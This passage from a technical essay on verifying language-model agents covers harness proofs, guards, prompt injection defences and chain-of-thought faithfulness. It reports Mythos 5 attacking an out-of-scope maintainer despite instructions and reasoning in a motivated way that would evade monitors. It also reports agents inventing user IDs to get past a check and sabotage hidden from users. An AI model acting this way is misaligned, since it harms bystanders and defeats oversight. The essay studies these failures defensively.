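The third plan uses a subgoal, choosing a random free direction, for which the agent also has no plan. When the agent reaches this subgoal, it calls the language model again and receives a fourth plan. The agent adds all four plans to its library and can reuse them for other objects, because they use variables instead of the word "home".

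The team ran this task five times with each of four models:

| Model | Runs that reached home | General plans per run | Misused goals or beliefs per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5 of 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 3 of 5 | 2.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 2 of 5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 of 5 | 3.8 | 0 |

The ranking means little because the models are now old and five runs are very few. The more interesting result is that how good a plan looked was a poor guide to whether it worked. Gemini's plans were the most general and used every goal and belief as intended, but they failed four times out of five. GPT-4.1 misused a goal about once per run and always succeeded. Someone approving plans by reading them might well have chosen the wrong ones.

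Ciatto and colleagues also require that generated plans use only actions the agent already has. Ordinary code can enforce this before a plan is added to the library, so it is the easiest property to keep. If an agent has no action for opening a valve, no generated plan can open one. The rule is less useful for an aircraft, where turning left may be safe or fatal depending on the situation.

Proofs that a goal eventually succeeds are harder to preserve. The third plan above is sensible, but a model checker would reject the claim that it always reaches home, since the agent could move back and forth between two free squares forever. Prism could give the more useful result that the agent reaches home with probability 1 if every square is reachable and each free direction has some fixed chance of being chosen.

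### Checking a plan before or after it joins the library

Ciatto and colleagues evaluated their plans by running them, by inspecting them and by having a language model compare them with an expert's. None of these methods covers every run. A stricter procedure would add the new plan to a copy of the program, recheck all the old properties with a model checker, and accept the plan only if they still hold.

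The checker would have to examine the whole program, because a plan that is harmless alone can cause trouble alongside others. Putting the new plan last in Gwendolen's list helps a little, since the agent then uses it only when no older plan applies. But its steps can still interleave with those of other intentions, the problem that made the rubble robot lift in the wrong square, and any belief it adds can trigger older plans.

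Plans with missing parts are another difficulty. When the agent on the grid receives its third plan, the subplan for choosing a direction does not exist yet. The language model could write all the subplans first, or the checker could assume that a missing subplan might do anything the agent can do. That assumption is safe but would probably make most properties fail.

Time also matters, since AJPF can take minutes or hours. Ciatto and colleagues suggest suspending only the intention that needs the new plan, so that the agent can continue its other work. A rover could wait an hour this way, but an aircraft whose brakes have just failed could not. The aircraft could still check a few small scenarios. Dennis and Fisher propose something similar for systems that learn their users' values, which would verify their ethical rules again against standard scenarios as they run and report any conflict.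 The checks on Ethan took under half a minute per formula, which was almost fast enough for this.

An agent usually asks for a new plan because something unexpected has happened, and that is when its environment model is most likely to be wrong. Checking plans before admitting them therefore suits foreseeable situations that nobody had time to program for. For unforeseen situations, Ethan's approach of accepting the plan and proving a property of the choice may be the best available, provided the labels come from a reliable source.

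Lawton and colleagues test generated plans during execution instead. In their system, a language model divides a task into steps and gives each step a condition that must hold afterwards. One example task is to work out how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. The plan is to look up his pace and the distance, divide, round and give the answer. After the distance step, the program checks that a value called `numerator` is known.

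This check takes little compute and involves no language model, but it confirms only that a value exists. If the agent looked up the distance to Mars, the check would pass even though the answer was wrong. A useful condition would have to restrict the value, for example to between 350,000 and 410,000 kilometres, and a person or program would have to supply those limits.

With Qwen3-8B, a small model, the agent correctly answered 9.4% of 53 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants. Starting with a library of plans from earlier runs did not change this figure. When the agent could try each question several times and revise its plans after wrong answers, it got 13.2% right in at least one round, though more attempts alone would also raise the score. Lawton and colleagues attribute the low scores mainly to unreliable web searches and poor use of tools. Their system does not use a model checker,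 and its language model also selects which stored plan to use for a new question, so a good plan may still run in the wrong situation.

### Is the hybrid worth the work?

Advocates of these hybrids mainly want to keep the reasons for an agent's actions readable. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, warn of "eliminativism", a trend towards building agents around machine learning and treating explicit beliefs and goals as unnecessary. They accept that this may be quicker and may do no harm in simple systems with few agents, but they think it undermines sound engineering in general. Lawton and colleagues add an argument about reliability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 30 steps without an error only about 4% of the time, so something outside the model has to catch its mistakes. (The calculation assumes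 that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself.)

When someone asks a ChatBDI agent how it handles a certain event, the agent returns its actual plan, and a language model paraphrases it. The paraphrase can be wrong even if the plan is right. Developers can read the plan and check the paraphrase against it, but a user who doesn't know Jason has to rely on the paraphrase.

One objection to hybrids is that they keep the tedious part of BDI programming, which is largely true of NatBDI. Lawton and colleagues point out that people have to write its plans by hand and that each plan fits only one task, so a plan for fetching a metal pot doesn't help with a glass jar. Generating plans saves some of this work, but Ciatto and colleagues still expect programmers to write the first plans. Programmers also have the added work of describing the goals, beliefs and actions in plain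 language so that the model can process them.

The other objection is that hybrids only move the errors into translation. ChatBDI's results support this, and Gatti and colleagues themselves list mistranslation and distortion of the agent's intent among the weaknesses of combining BDI agents with language models. But these errors occur at a known point, so a developer can log each sentence next to the belief it produced and find the bid of 2,550 euros that should have been 255. Programmers can also decide which beliefs may come from a language model. In Ethan, the belief that the brakes have failed comes from the vehicle's sensors. If the guards on dangerous actions use only beliefs of this kind, a mistranslated message cannot make those guards true.

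## A language model as the deliberation step: which proofs survive

A hybrid keeps at least part of a BDI program around its language model. An ordinary language model agent has no such program, so the harness is the only part that people can read and verify. Some of the older proofs still hold, though, because the harness carries out everything the agent does.

### The reasoning cycle, stage by stage

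Gwendolen's six stages correspond roughly to the following steps in a language model agent:

| Stage in Gwendolen | In a language model agent | Readable code? |
|---|---|---|
| E: fetch percepts and update beliefs | the harness adds the latest tool result to the record | yes |
| F: turn messages into intentions | the harness adds the user's message to the same record | yes |
| A: select an intention | the model continues with one task or another | no |
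| B: collect the applicable plans | no separate step | no |
| C: take the first plan | the model requests an action | no |
| D: execute one step | the harness parses the request and runs the tool | yes |

The deliberation step, stages A to C, now happens inside the model. Proofs that relied on a plan's guard or on the order of the plans no longer apply, because there are no plans. One can still prove properties of stages D to F, such as which actions the harness will execute and with which arguments. Some harnesses move part of the deliberation back into code, for example by offering the model only the tools it may use at the moment, which is a simple version of stage B.

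*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) maps beliefs to the agent's memory, desires to goals and constraints, and intentions to active plans and tool calls. A model checker could look up a queued tool call about as easily as a Gwendolen intention. Memory is harder to check because it is often free text. Whether the model itself has beliefs that a property could refer to is a separate question.

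### An arbitrary chooser

Since nobody can read the deliberation step, the cautious approach is to assume that the model may return any action each time the harness calls it. AJPF's random environments treat the outside world the same way.

In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) do this in Dafny, a language with a built-in program verifier. They declare the model as a method that returns an action but has no body, so Dafny has to prove that the harness behaves correctly for every action the method might return.

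Such a proof covers the real model because an arbitrary chooser could give any answer the real model gives. Every run that is possible with the real model is therefore also possible with the arbitrary chooser. If a temporal property holds on every run with the arbitrary chooser, it also holds on every run with the real model. This remains true when the model's answers are sampled randomly, because each run still consists of one particular sequence of answers.

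A failed proof may be a false alarm. The checker has found a run that violates the property, but the real model might never make the choices on that run. With a Gwendolen program, the programmer can replay the counterexample and find the bug. With a language model, a replay may show that the model does make the bad choice, but even a hundred replays without that choice can't rule it out.

The larger set also has to include the cases where the model returns nonsense, or returns nothing because the connection failed. If the arbitrary chooser always returns a valid action, a proof that the agent eventually does something may not hold when the model is offline.

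The agent must also have no way to act except through the harness, a condition Moon and Varshney call "effect exclusivity". To prove their theorem, they start from a simple specification that obeys the safety policy whatever actions arrive. They then show that each step of the harness matches a step of the specification with the same action, and that the policy carries over from the specification to the harness. Every run of the harness therefore obeys the policy too. If the agent can also open a network connection directly, the theorem does not cover what it does over that connection.

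Using an arbitrary chooser returns to a method that Dennis and colleagues criticised. Some engineers who verified systems combining software decisions with continuous physics had left out the decision-making and allowed every possible outcome. The checker then reported problems in states that the real system never reaches, because its decision-making rules them out. Dennis and colleagues called these reports "false negatives" and instead checked the decision-making program itself. A language model agent has no such program to check, so researchers again have to allow every possible outcome and accept the false alarms.

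In small cases, one can still check a particular model's choices. The tool in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each state to the model in a prompt, parses the action the model chooses and explores only the states that those choices lead to. "Memoryless" means that each decision depends only on the current state. The vehicle can perceive an obstacle, a path, both or neither, so four prompts would be enough if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If the model also saw the percepts from the previous nine decisions, there would be over a million possible prompts.

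### Stop or go

Suppose a language model drives that vehicle by answering "stop" or "go". Before each call, the harness copies the sensors' report into two stored beliefs, `obstacle` and `path`. After each action, the sensors may report any of the four combinations of true and false for these beliefs. A transition consists of the current situation, the model's answer and the next situation.

The safety property has to refer to the moment of choice. With AJPF's operator A, an obstacle that appears just after a perfectly safe "go" would look like a violation, so CASP's operator Does is more suitable. Leaving out the agent's name, the four properties are:

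- □(Does(go) → ¬B(obstacle)): the vehicle never goes while it believes there is an obstacle.
- □(Does(go) → ¬P(obstacle)): it never goes while its sensors report an obstacle.
- □(B(obstacle) → ◇Does(stop)): whenever it believes there is an obstacle, it eventually stops.
- □(□(B(path) ∧ ¬B(obstacle)) → ◇Does(go)): whenever the path stays clear from then on, it eventually goes.

Under **free choice**, the harness executes whatever the model chooses. Four combinations of beliefs, two actions and four possible next reports give 32 transitions. In eight of them, the vehicle goes despite an obstacle. All four properties fail, since the model may also choose "go" forever or "stop" forever.

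**Guarded choice.** The harness now checks a guard before it executes an action. The guards from the Gwendolen program are not sufficient, because that program also relied on the order of its plans. A language model has no such order, so with those guards it could still go when there was both a path and an obstacle. The guard for "go" therefore has to rule out an obstacle explicitly: `{B path, ~B obstacle}`. "Stop" needs no guard. The model can now go in only one of the four combinations of path and obstacle, which leaves five choices and 20 transitions.

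If the model requests a forbidden action or takes too long, the harness stops the vehicle. Both safety properties and the property about stopping hold. The property about stopping depends on this fallback. If the harness only rejected the request and queried the model again, the model could keep requesting "go", and the harness would never command the vehicle to stop.

**Writable beliefs.** The guards stay the same, but the model can now replace the stored beliefs with any of the four combinations, much as some agents edit their own memory. The beliefs may then differ from the sensors' report, so there are 16 situations. Each allows four ways to rewrite the beliefs, which gives 64 transitions. Actions add another 80 (four possible reports × five permitted choices × four possible next reports), for a total of 144.

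The vehicle still never goes while it believes there is an obstacle. But the model can delete the belief `obstacle`, add `path` and then make the vehicle go. In eight transitions, the vehicle goes even though its sensors report an obstacle.

| | Free choice | Guarded choice | Writable beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | 32 | 20 | 144 |
| Never goes while it believes there is an obstacle | fails | holds | holds |
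| Never goes while its sensors report an obstacle | fails | holds | **fails** |
| Eventually stops if it believes there is an obstacle | fails | holds | fails |
| Eventually goes if the path stays clear | fails | fails | fails |

An attacker could have steered the satellites in a similar way, by choosing their beliefs. In a language model agent, the model itself can do this unless the harness lets only the sensors write the beliefs that the guards use. *PerMIT* (2026) addresses the same problem for agents with long-term memory. Its computer-checked theorems about the memory's integrity hold for any agent strategy.

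The property in the last row fails everywhere because the model is always allowed to stop. One could add the premise that if "go" remains permitted, the model eventually chooses it. The satellite proofs also had premises of this kind, but this one is an assumption about the language model, and the purpose of the arbitrary chooser was to avoid such assumptions. Tests can make the premise plausible but can't prove it.

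The example also assumes, as AJPF's environments do, that percepts change only after the agent has acted. But if a language model takes two seconds to answer, a car at 100 km/h travels 56 metres before the answer arrives. The harness therefore has to update the beliefs and check the guard after it receives the answer, or the vehicle may drive into an obstacle that appeared while the model was answering.

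### Text, injected instructions and new models

Model checking needs a finite number of states, but a language model agent's text record keeps growing, so the agent never returns to an earlier state. If the checker treats the language model as an arbitrary chooser, it can ignore the record, because the chooser may return any action whatever the record contains. This only works if the harness ignores the text too. If the harness allows a payment whenever the word "approved" appears in the record, the checker has to keep track of whether that word has appeared. Without the text, the checker also can't verify properties that depend on what the text means. Moon and Varshney say, for example, that their method can't establish that an agent is truthful.

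In Gwendolen, a percept can trigger only plans that a programmer has written, but a language model agent may also obey instructions in the text it reads, such as "transfer the money to this account" on a web page. This is called prompt injection. A proof based on an arbitrary chooser still holds, because it already covers every action the model might request, but the guards become harder to write. A guard should allow a $50 payment to an account the user named but block one to an account named by a web page. The amount and account number can be the same in both cases, so the guard must also check where the account number came from.

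A proof that treats the language model as an arbitrary chooser remains valid when a newer model replaces it, because the proof doesn't depend on which model is used. Changing a Gwendolen plan, by contrast, requires a new check. Replacing the model does require repeating any tests of how often the agent completes its tasks, and any proofs about a particular model's choices.

However, the proof may matter less with a more capable model. If the harness lets the agent run any command on a computer, a proof that the agent acts only by running commands rules out almost nothing, and a better model may find harmful commands that the old one never tried. Moon and Varshney therefore advise developers to offer a small set of narrowly defined actions.

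### Harnesses with machine-checked proofs

Moon and Varshney tried their method on PocketFlow, a very small framework for language model agents. They proved that its harness reads files only inside a chosen folder, calls only tools on an approved list and stops after a set number of steps. Dafny took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through the program. Language models wrote the specifications and proofs, using 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens (pieces of text) per run.

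The proofs assume that Dafny's compiler works correctly and that another piece of code correctly turns the model's text into an action. The specification can also require nothing without anyone noticing. For one agent, the template for the safety rules didn't match what the agent did. In one variant of the experiment, the language model left the relevant field blank, so the rule about that field was true only because it never applied, yet the specification passed all three of the researchers' quality checks. The early aircraft property about turning right had a similar flaw.

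*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) goes further and verifies the interpreter that runs the agent. The interpreter is for a small programming language called LLMbda. It is written in Lean, a proof assistant, and is the harness that calls the language model. The MCAPL team never had such a proof for the interpreters they built with AIL.

LLMbda tracks where data came from. Each value can carry a label, such as "untrusted" or "secret", and anything computed from a labelled value gets the same label. A tool for sending money can refuse arguments labelled "untrusted", which solves the problem of the account number on the web page. The main theorem is that labelled data cannot influence any result that lacks the label, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including those the model writes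 while the agent is running.

Labels are easy to get wrong without a proof. Garby and colleagues found a leak in CaMeL, a well-known system that also tracks labels. A program sets `rich` to true, then changes it to false unless the user's bank balance is high. CaMeL marks `rich` as secret only if the program makes the change. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so `rich` stays public and reveals that the balance is high.

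They also tested an agent written in LLMbda on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. Only two attacks succeeded in 1,296 runs under attack, which covered 16 tasks, nine attacks and three models, with three repetitions each. In both, the user asked the agent to read a file and pay whatever it said, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent followed the attacker's instructions because LLMbda lets a program "endorse" untrusted data, or declare it trustworthy.

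Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack but also completes fewer tasks. With Qwen3.7-plus and no attacks, it completed 30 of 48 runs, compared with 36 with endorsement. CaMeL, tested with other models, completed 18 of 48 with its safety rules switched on.

Few attacks succeeded, partly because the model writes its program before it reads any untrusted data. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs an action that this program would never contain, so the labels hardly matter. The other 47 combinations are a better test of the labels. The bank was also simulated inside LLMbda, and Garby and colleagues say that a better model would include interactions with outside tools.

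With several agents, a guard that checks only one agent's data may not be enough. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One proposes a purchase of $45,000 and the other a purchase of $60,000. Each purchase is within the budget, but together they exceed it by $5,000.

In Sterling's design, Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes to the shared data, which has a fixed structure. A central program, the "meta-agent", checks each proposal against a list of rules, such as the spending limit, and accepts it only if all the rules would still hold. It records every decision in a log that nobody can alter. Sterling proves that the rules always hold whatever the agents propose, even if an attacker controls them. The proofs don't show that the rules express the real policy, and they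 don't cover the harness that records information from outside. They also don't show that the agents ever get anything done, which Sterling treats separately.

In the systems above, the parts people must trust without proof are mostly ordinary code. Proofs about such code used to take a lot of manual work, but language models wrote the proofs for PocketFlow. Similar proofs could cover a harness's parser and libraries, but someone would still have to decide what the guards should be.

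### What enforcement costs

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language model agents. In one result that shows the difference between safety and progress, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions in customer service tasks, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents often invented user IDs to get past the identity check, and then got stuck.

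This test used two fairly small models, and stronger ones might do much better. The way a harness enforces its rules matters too. A system called Agent-C restricts the model's output as the model writes it, so that it can produce only permitted actions, rather than waiting for it to request a forbidden one. Dantas and colleagues report that this raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion score from 66.1% to 70.6%. Guarded choice therefore need not make an agent less useful, provided the harness steers the model towards a permitted action.

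Writing the rules is still difficult. In one benchmark, GPT-4o translated planning problems from English into a formal language. Its translations were grammatically valid 96.1% of the time but had the right meaning only 24.8% of the time. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones probably do better. But a checker can't detect a translation that has the wrong meaning, because it is given only the formal version.

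The review also found that existing systems for verifying plans handle about 5 to 30 actions, while a long programming task may need hundreds. Of six enforcement systems it compared, only one reported in milliseconds how much its checks slow the agent down. Dantas and colleagues list ten open problems, including agents that make up their plans as they go and groups of interacting agents.

The review rates the certainty of seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low", usually because each rests on one or two studies. The review also has gaps. One person did most of the study selection, and a later check found 11 relevant studies that the selection had missed. The main search ended in May 2026, and LLMbda is not among the 38 studies.

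### Should the BDI structure come back?

Researchers disagree about how much of the old structure to rebuild around a language model. Nowaczyk wants to keep most of it. He argues that a language model may suggest beliefs and draft plans, but other components should decide by explicit rules whether to adopt them, when to continue and when to reconsider. In his example, an agent looks after a vehicle fleet's batteries. When a battery overheats, the model might suggest that fast charging has unbalanced its cells, and propose running a simulation and then reducing the vehicle's power. Other components check the proposal, run the simulation and reduce the power only if the predicted risk is too high. They can reverse the reduction later.

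The best argument for explicit intentions is that they make some proofs of progress possible again. If the harness has to query the model before every step, we can't prove progress, because a model treated as an arbitrary chooser can abandon the task at any point. But if the harness adopts a whole plan and carries out the steps itself, we can prove that it eventually finishes the plan unless a step fails or one of the rules for reconsidering applies. The proof doesn't show that the plan is a good one.

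Verifying only the harness takes much less work, because nobody has to define a vocabulary of beliefs or translate the model's text into it. The proof also stays valid when a better model comes out, and even simple checks can find real mistakes. *Agentproof* (2026) describes a tool that checks the graph of steps an agent can follow for dead ends, unreachable exits and missing requests for human approval. Dantas and colleagues report that it found structural defects in 27% of 18 such workflows, and that 55% violated a rule about human approval. The tool can check a graph of 5,000 steps in less than a second.

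Adding beliefs and plans can also make an agent look more trustworthy than it is. When the vehicle's beliefs were writable, it could still drive at an obstacle that its sensors had reported, even though its beliefs were explicit and a theorem about them was true.

The two positions are closer than they seem, because a harness with useful guards needs something like beliefs. The vehicle's harness had to store whether there was an obstacle, and LLMbda has to store where each value came from. The customer service agents could invent user IDs because nothing checked the IDs against a list of real ones. Dantas and colleagues suggest such a check, and none of the seven systems they compared has a full version of it. For safety, it therefore makes sense for the harness to store the facts its guards need, take them from sources the model can't alter, and leave the rest to the model.

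Explicit intentions are worth the extra work when an agent must not leave a task half done. A guard can stop an agent from opening a valve without permission, but it can't make the model close the valve afterwards. A harness that has adopted the plan "open the valve, take a sample, close the valve" can close the valve without calling the model again.

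## Whether a language model agent has beliefs that a property can refer to

In a BDI program, a property about the agent's beliefs refers to the same stored data that the guards on its plans check. The interpreter's code ensures that the agent acts on these beliefs, so no experiment is needed to show it.

A proof of □(B(obstacle) → ◇Does(stop)) requires a definite place to look for the belief, and the contents of that place must help determine the action. For a language model agent, one could look in a store that the harness keeps, in the reasoning that the model writes before it acts, or in the numbers that the model computes internally. Each choice gives B(f) a different meaning, so B(f) can be true under one and false under another for the same agent at the same moment.

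### Facts that the harness stores

The meaning closest to Gwendolen's is that B(f) is true when f is in the harness's store. If the store has a fixed format, a checker can look f up. If it is free text, a person or another model has to judge whether the text expresses f.

Storing a fact does not ensure that a language model will act on it. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with older knowledge-based systems, which have a "tell" operation that adds a fact to a permanent store and can revise related facts. Language models have no equivalent. If a prompt names a new chief executive of Google, the model can use that name in the current conversation, but what it learned in training stays the same. A harness can repeat the fact in every prompt, but no rule determines whether it prevails over the rest of the prompt and what the model learned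 in training.

An experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows how much difference stored text can make. In July 2026, AISI tested how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated network, deliberately allowing internet access and turning the model's cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most serious case, it attacked an open-source project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

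During long tasks like this one, a summary periodically replaces the agent's record, which would otherwise outgrow the model's input limit. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) edited the summary from just before a key step of the attack and let Mythos 5 continue from it in a simulation without internet access. They added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was not an authorised target and that the attack would affect real people. With all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. They then added a section stating that the accounts were real and out of scope, with the instruction "DO NOT ATTACK". Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

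So the facts alone had no visible effect on what the model did, while an explicit instruction had a large but incomplete effect. The test was somewhat unusual, because the summary still listed the attack among its next steps, contradicting the instruction, and because operators would normally put such a limit in the system prompt or the user's message. But a stored belief reliably governs an action only if the harness's own guards read it. A guard that checked a stored belief `out_of_scope(X)` before every action against X would have blocked the attack in all 25 runs, whatever else the summary contained.

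### What the model writes before it acts

Many current models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. B(f) could mean that this reasoning asserts f. Checking this requires deciding what counts as an assertion. Järviniemi and colleagues had another model classify the reasoning, and they distinguished raising a possibility from accepting it as a working premise. Even so, in a wider set of simulated exercises, models often accepted in one part of a run that the online services were real and in another that they were simulated. A Gwendolen agent can also hold contradictory beliefs, as the aircraft with two fuel readings did, but its programmer can add a step that deletes the older belief.

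The more serious problem is that the reasoning may omit what caused the choice. Anthropic's 2025 study "Reasoning models don't always say what they think", by Chen and colleagues, tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model changes its answer because of the hint, its reasoning ought to mention the hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so lack of space was not the reason for the omission. When reinforcement learning taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

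Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these in which the reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, this share was 53.9% for hints that appealed to the user's opinion and 35.5% for those that appealed to consistency.

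These rates depend partly on the method used to classify the reasoning. Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on the user's opinion, agreement between methods was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If B(f) depended on such a classifier, two checkers could examine the same run and disagree about whether the agent believed f.

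A property about what an agent believes should not rely on what the agent reports to its user, because the report can differ from the agent's reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), words related to the hint appear in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. This count is crude, because a keyword can appear without any admission that the hint mattered. But UK AISI found a similar difference in tests where an agent had already begun to sabotage its task. When Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning did not match the work it presented to the user in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for two other Claude models.

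All of these tests look for a known cause in the text. Another approach is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. Young describes an experiment in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. These changes affected the answer much more on some tasks than on others, so there is no general rule about whether written reasoning drives what a model does.

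Mayne and colleagues introduced a newer measure in 2026, which tests whether the reasoning helps to predict the model's other choices. As *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) explains, a predictor model sees another model's answer and reasoning for one question and predicts that model's answer to a slightly different question. The score depends on how much more accurate the predictor is with the reasoning than without it. Suppose a model driving the vehicle writes that it is stopping because of an obstacle. The predictor would predict that the vehicle goes once the obstacle is removed. If the vehicle still stops, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete.

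This comes closer to what a BDI property needs, because a guard also determines what the agent would do in other situations. Anyone who can read a Gwendolen agent's plans can work out its choice for any set of beliefs. A language model's score is an average over the questions tested.

The same work also measures monitorability, which is whether a monitor that reads only the reasoning can detect that something influenced the answer. The score multiplies the share of influenced answers that the monitor catches by the share of uninfluenced answers that it lets pass, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero. Reasoning can help catch bad behaviour even if it does not fully explain how the model decided. A proof requires more, because it must hold on every run. Even the best model in Young's test did not acknowledge the hint in its reasoning for about one in ten influenced answers.

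Anyone basing a safety argument on written reasoning would also have trouble finding faithfulness figures for the newest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but use different methods. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 frontier models from outside the companies, which suggests that a common standard is feasible.

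### Representations inside the model

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers that represent the text so far. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a particular fact from these numbers. To build one for `obstacle`, researchers would run the model on many descriptions of roads with and without obstacles, record the numbers, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. B(obstacle) would then mean that the probe's output is above some threshold. Checking this requires access to the model's internal numbers, which the developer has but most customers do not.

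Probes can detect things that the written reasoning does not show. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* describes a 2026 study of "reasoning theater", which used probes to show that models can settle on an answer early and then keep writing as if they were still working it out. The probes could predict a model's answer while its text still made it seem undecided.

That result shows that the model's internal numbers contain information about the coming answer, but showing that a particular belief caused an action requires more evidence. A probe for obstacles may have learned to respond to the word "obstacle", and so would also respond to "no obstacle ahead". Or it may correctly detect that the internal numbers encode the obstacle, even though the model's choice of action doesn't depend on that information. To rule out this second possibility, researchers would have to change the internal numbers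 so that the probe's output flips, leave the prompt as it is, and see whether the model switches from "stop" to "go". A reliable switch would be better evidence that a belief drives an action than anything in the written reasoning.

Probe results would be evidence only about the situations that the researchers tried. A Gwendolen guard works the same way in every state because the interpreter always evaluates it, whereas nothing forces a language model to use the same internal representation in an unfamiliar situation. Each new model also needs new probes and new tests, because it computes different numbers.

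The training examples determine what a probe for a concept like `harmful` detects. If people label the examples, the probe learns their idea of harm, or whatever else the examples have in common. The model's choices may depend on a different distinction.

### What Mythos 5 answered and what it did

The satellite researchers verified what an agent chooses given what it believes. A natural property of this kind for a language model agent is that it never chooses an action it believes to be harmful:

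□(Does(a) → ¬B(harmful(a)))

In AISI's experiments with Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues varied the number of clarifications in the summary from 0 to 16 in steps of two, and ran the simulation 25 times for each number. They also gave Mythos 5 the same summaries and, instead of letting it continue, asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise. At about four clarifications, on average, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. More clarifications made this answer more frequent but did not make the attacks rarer.

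Whether Mythos 5 violated the property depends on where one looks for the belief:

| Source of the belief | What Järviniemi and colleagues found, with many clarifications | Does the property hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The stored summary | It contained the information that the attack would affect real people. | no |
| Answers to direct questions | Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. | usually not |
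| Written reasoning during the attack | Many runs contained no reasoning about harm, and others contained statements that the maintainer was simulated. | in many runs, yes |

The last row is the most worrying because an agent that never considers harm satisfies the property, just as an agent with failed sensors satisfies □¬B bad. Depending on the model tested, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

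Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people, and Mythos 5 was the most extreme case. But the result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and actions. So "what the model answers when asked" is not a single belief either. The exception, Opus 5.5, never attacked, but it mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test, so it might behave differently elsewhere.

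The gap has two possible explanations. Anthropic distinguishes a model that fails to recognise a harm from one that recognises it and proceeds anyway. Mythos 5 may not have considered harm while working on the task, whereas a direct question about harm makes it do so. If so, the question produced the belief, and the model did not act against a belief it already had. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its safety training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they lacked the information about its training to test this.

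They also found signs that the task influenced the stated beliefs. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often answered no and gave reasons that don't support that conclusion. The most common was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, so the maintainer must be an AI, but many human programmers have such files. There were 15 kinds of invalid reason, and all of them favoured the conclusion that made the attack acceptable. As the attack went on, Mythos 5 answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated. But another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed during that time and judged that it mostly didn't support this change. The observations pointed away from a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, and towards one in only one run.

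Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning. In a BDI agent, percepts change the beliefs and the beliefs select the actions, but here the chosen course of action seems to have shaped the beliefs. A property about acting on beliefs can then hold while the agent does what the property was supposed to prevent, as with the vehicle that could rewrite its own beliefs. Such reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed a similar incident because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

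This evidence is limited because it comes from simulated cybersecurity exercises and consists of text from the same models whose honesty is in question. Suspicion about the simulation probably does not explain the results for Mythos 5, because only 9% of the runs the researchers checked for this showed the model considering whether its tool results were simulated. But without reading the model's internal representations, nobody can tell whether Mythos 5 had registered that the maintainer was real while it wrote the opposite.

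### Were BDI beliefs any more real?

One might reply that the BDI researchers never claimed their agents had real beliefs. Webster and colleagues wrote that "the BDI architecture is metaphorical" in their unmanned aircraft, and that they did not mean beliefs, desires or intentions in the full human sense. They used these words because people naturally describe decisions that way. If a line of data such as `fuel(level,200,2)` counts as a belief, it seems unfair to demand more of a language model.

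No BDI proof depends on the agent having a mind, which is a good answer to the objection that language models don't have one. For example, AJPF's belief operator B could be renamed "stored" and every theorem would still be true.

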